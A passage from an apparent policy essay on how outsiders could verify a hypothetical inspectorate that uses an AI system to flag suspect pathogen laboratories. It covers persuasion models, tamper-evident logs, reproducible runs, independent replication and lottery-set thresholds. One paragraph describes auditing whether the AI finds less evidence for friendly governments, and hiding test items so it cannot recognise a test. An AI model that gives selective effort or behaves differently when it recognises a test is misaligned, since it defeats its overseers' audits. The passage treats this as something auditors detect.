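Cancellation is still a weakness. An executive who adopts an honest plan to sell shares, and then learns from inside information that the price will rise, can cancel the plan and profit by keeping the shares. Because no trade takes place, there is no insider trading to prosecute, although the cancellation can cast doubt on whether the executive adopted the plan in good faith. If the inspectorate could suspend its rule for a month, even openly, it could likewise use what it knew privately to decide when to do so.

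A single trading plan seldom reveals abuse, since an executive may sell before bad news by luck. Researchers found the pattern by comparing thousands of plans. In a decade, the inspectorate may publish only a few findings before elections, too few for this kind of comparison, so outsiders would need a way to check individual cases.

### What message counts can reveal

Outsiders can often count an authority's messages even when they cannot see how it reaches its decisions. If the inspectorate's rule should produce alerts for about 60 of every 100 suspects, issuing alerts for all 100 would show that it had broken the rule. Lin and Liu (2022), in *Credible Persuasion*, ask when this kind of counting is enough. They call a disclosure policy credible if the sender could not gain by swapping messages between cases without changing how often each message is sent.

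In their examples, 30 of every 100 cars or students are good. Like the persuasive alert rule, the policy passes all 30 good ones and 30 of the bad ones. Half of those that pass are then good, which is just enough for buyers and employers to accept anything that passes. The sender could secretly fail the 30 good ones and pass 30 more bad ones, and the number of passes would still be 60.

The used-car seller earns 2 from every sale and values an unsold good car at 1. The school earns 2 for placing a good student and 1 for placing a weak one. The last row adds an inspectorate that gains 1 from every inspection, whether or not the laboratory is guilty.

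| Sender | Payoff from following the policy | Payoff after the swap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Used-car seller | 120 | 150 |
| School | 90 | 60 |
| Inspectorate | 60 | 60 |

Buyers should not trust the seller's passes, because the seller would cheat. Lin and Liu show that no car would sell in this market if buyers could see only how often cars pass. The school's policy is credible because the school would lose by cheating.

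The inspectorate's policy also counts as credible, because it gains nothing from the swap. Lin and Liu prove that every policy passes their test if the sender's payoff does not depend on the truth. But such an inspectorate also loses nothing by cheating, so even the smallest additional motive could lead it to cheat. Suppose half of the 100 suspects work for friendly governments and half for unfriendly ones, with 15 violators in each half. Under the proper rule, the inspectorate issues 30 alerts on each side. It could instead issue 50 against the unfriendly governments and 10 against the friendly ones without changing the total of 60.

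Auditors could catch this by counting cases separately for each group of governments and for the weeks before elections. But finer divisions leave fewer cases in each group, and a country with only two suspect laboratories would have almost none to count.

*Ex-post Individually Rational Bayesian Persuasion* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) proposes a different protection, which is to avoid rules that require a sender to publish information that leaves it worse off than silence would. In its example, a credit agency wants lenders to approve loans. A lender gives a small loan if repayment is at least 30 percent likely and a huge one if it is certain. The agency values a small loan at 1 and a huge one at 10. If half the borrowers are reliable, full disclosure is worth 5 to the agency on average. But each time it exposes a bad borrower, it loses a small loan that silence would have secured,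 so it may be tempted to say nothing. The best rule without that temptation is worth only about 3.6 and leaves some bad borrowers hidden.

Hiding violators would be a poor way to make the inspectorate more trustworthy. The idea is more useful for identifying the notices the inspectorate would most like to suppress, such as a correction admitting that it accused an innocent laboratory. Another body could have the power to publish those notices.

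### Checking a single finding

To check an individual notice, outsiders need to know that the inspectorate used the right evidence, followed the rule and did the work properly.

Courts and auditors can check the evidence with a log that the inspectorate can add to but not delete from. When a document arrives, the system computes a cryptographic fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the document, and immediately publishes the code in the log. The document can stay secret. A court or auditor who later receives it can recompute the code to confirm that the document is unaltered and arrived at the recorded time. This would make it hard for the inspectorate to claim that decisive evidence came in after Friday's cut-off. But the log doesn't show whether a document is true. It also doesn't show whether the inspectorate logged everything it received, so sources should get a receipt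 for each submission and be able to check that the submission appears in the log.

Auditors can check the calculation by running it again if they have a frozen copy of the AI system, the same evidence and the same settings for any random steps. Computer chips can round numbers slightly differently when they do the same calculation in a different order, so the rule should specify how to round a result close to 75 percent. A perfect match shows only that this system produces 80 percent from this evidence. If the system has a political bias, the second run will have it too.

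Independent replication can reveal such a bias. Suppose two other organisations build their own systems, and the rule uses the middle of the three estimates. If the inspectorate reports 74 percent and the others report 80 and 81, the official figure is 80, and the laboratory appears in the notice. One biased system cannot move the result outside the range of the other two. But systems trained on similar data may share a bias, and all three depend on the same evidence. The satellites in Zou's study were a stronger check because they measured the pollution again by a different method.

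An outside team could do something similar for neglected cases by inspecting a random sample of the laboratories that the inspectorate left alone. If 10 percent of those laboratories were violators, a sample of 30 would include at least one violator 96 percent of the time.

Effort is the hardest thing to verify. An inspectorate that investigated friendly governments less thoroughly, for example by dropping promising leads early, could still have a complete log and a reproducible result.

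Auditors could adapt the name-swapping test described earlier to compare how much evidence the AI finds in matched cases. Suppose the AI finds 16 percent of the hidden items when the government is unfriendly and 10 percent when it is friendly. Auditors would need about 490 independent items for each type of government to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference. Hiding some of the items in the inspectorate's real caseload would make the test harder for the AI to recognise.

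### Whether to keep the threshold secret

A laboratory that doesn't know the threshold can't aim to stay just below it, but outsiders can't check whether the inspectorate follows a secret threshold. If the inspectorate names one laboratory at 80 percent and leaves out another at 78, readers can't tell whether it applied a threshold of 79 or was protecting the second laboratory. Its silence is also harder to interpret, because readers don't know what level would have led it to speak.

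Secret thresholds also tend to leak. Each notice shows a probability that was high enough, so governments can gradually work out the threshold, and those with good intelligence services will do so first. Openness has a downside too, even for rules designed with gaming in mind, as the 9.3 percent loss in Kenya shows. That downside is probably worth accepting for an authority whose main problem is that people can't verify its motives, unless gaming turns out to be far more damaging for pathogens than it was for phone records.

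If the authority sets a threshold late, it can mostly avoid choosing between keeping the number secret and making it public. The inspectorate would lock its estimates at Friday's cut-off. A public lottery would then set that month's threshold between 70 and 80 percent, and Monday's notice would state it. Because the number would not exist until the draw, nobody could leak it beforehand, and the inspectorate could not deliberately stop an investigation just short of it. After the draw, anyone could check how the inspectorate had applied the threshold.

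The laboratory in the election case, at 80 percent, would appear in the notice whatever the draw. A laboratory at 74 percent would have a 40 percent chance of appearing, and its government would have good reason to complain that a lottery had decided whether voters heard about the laboratory. A narrower range would leave fewer cases to chance but make it easier for a laboratory to aim just below the range.
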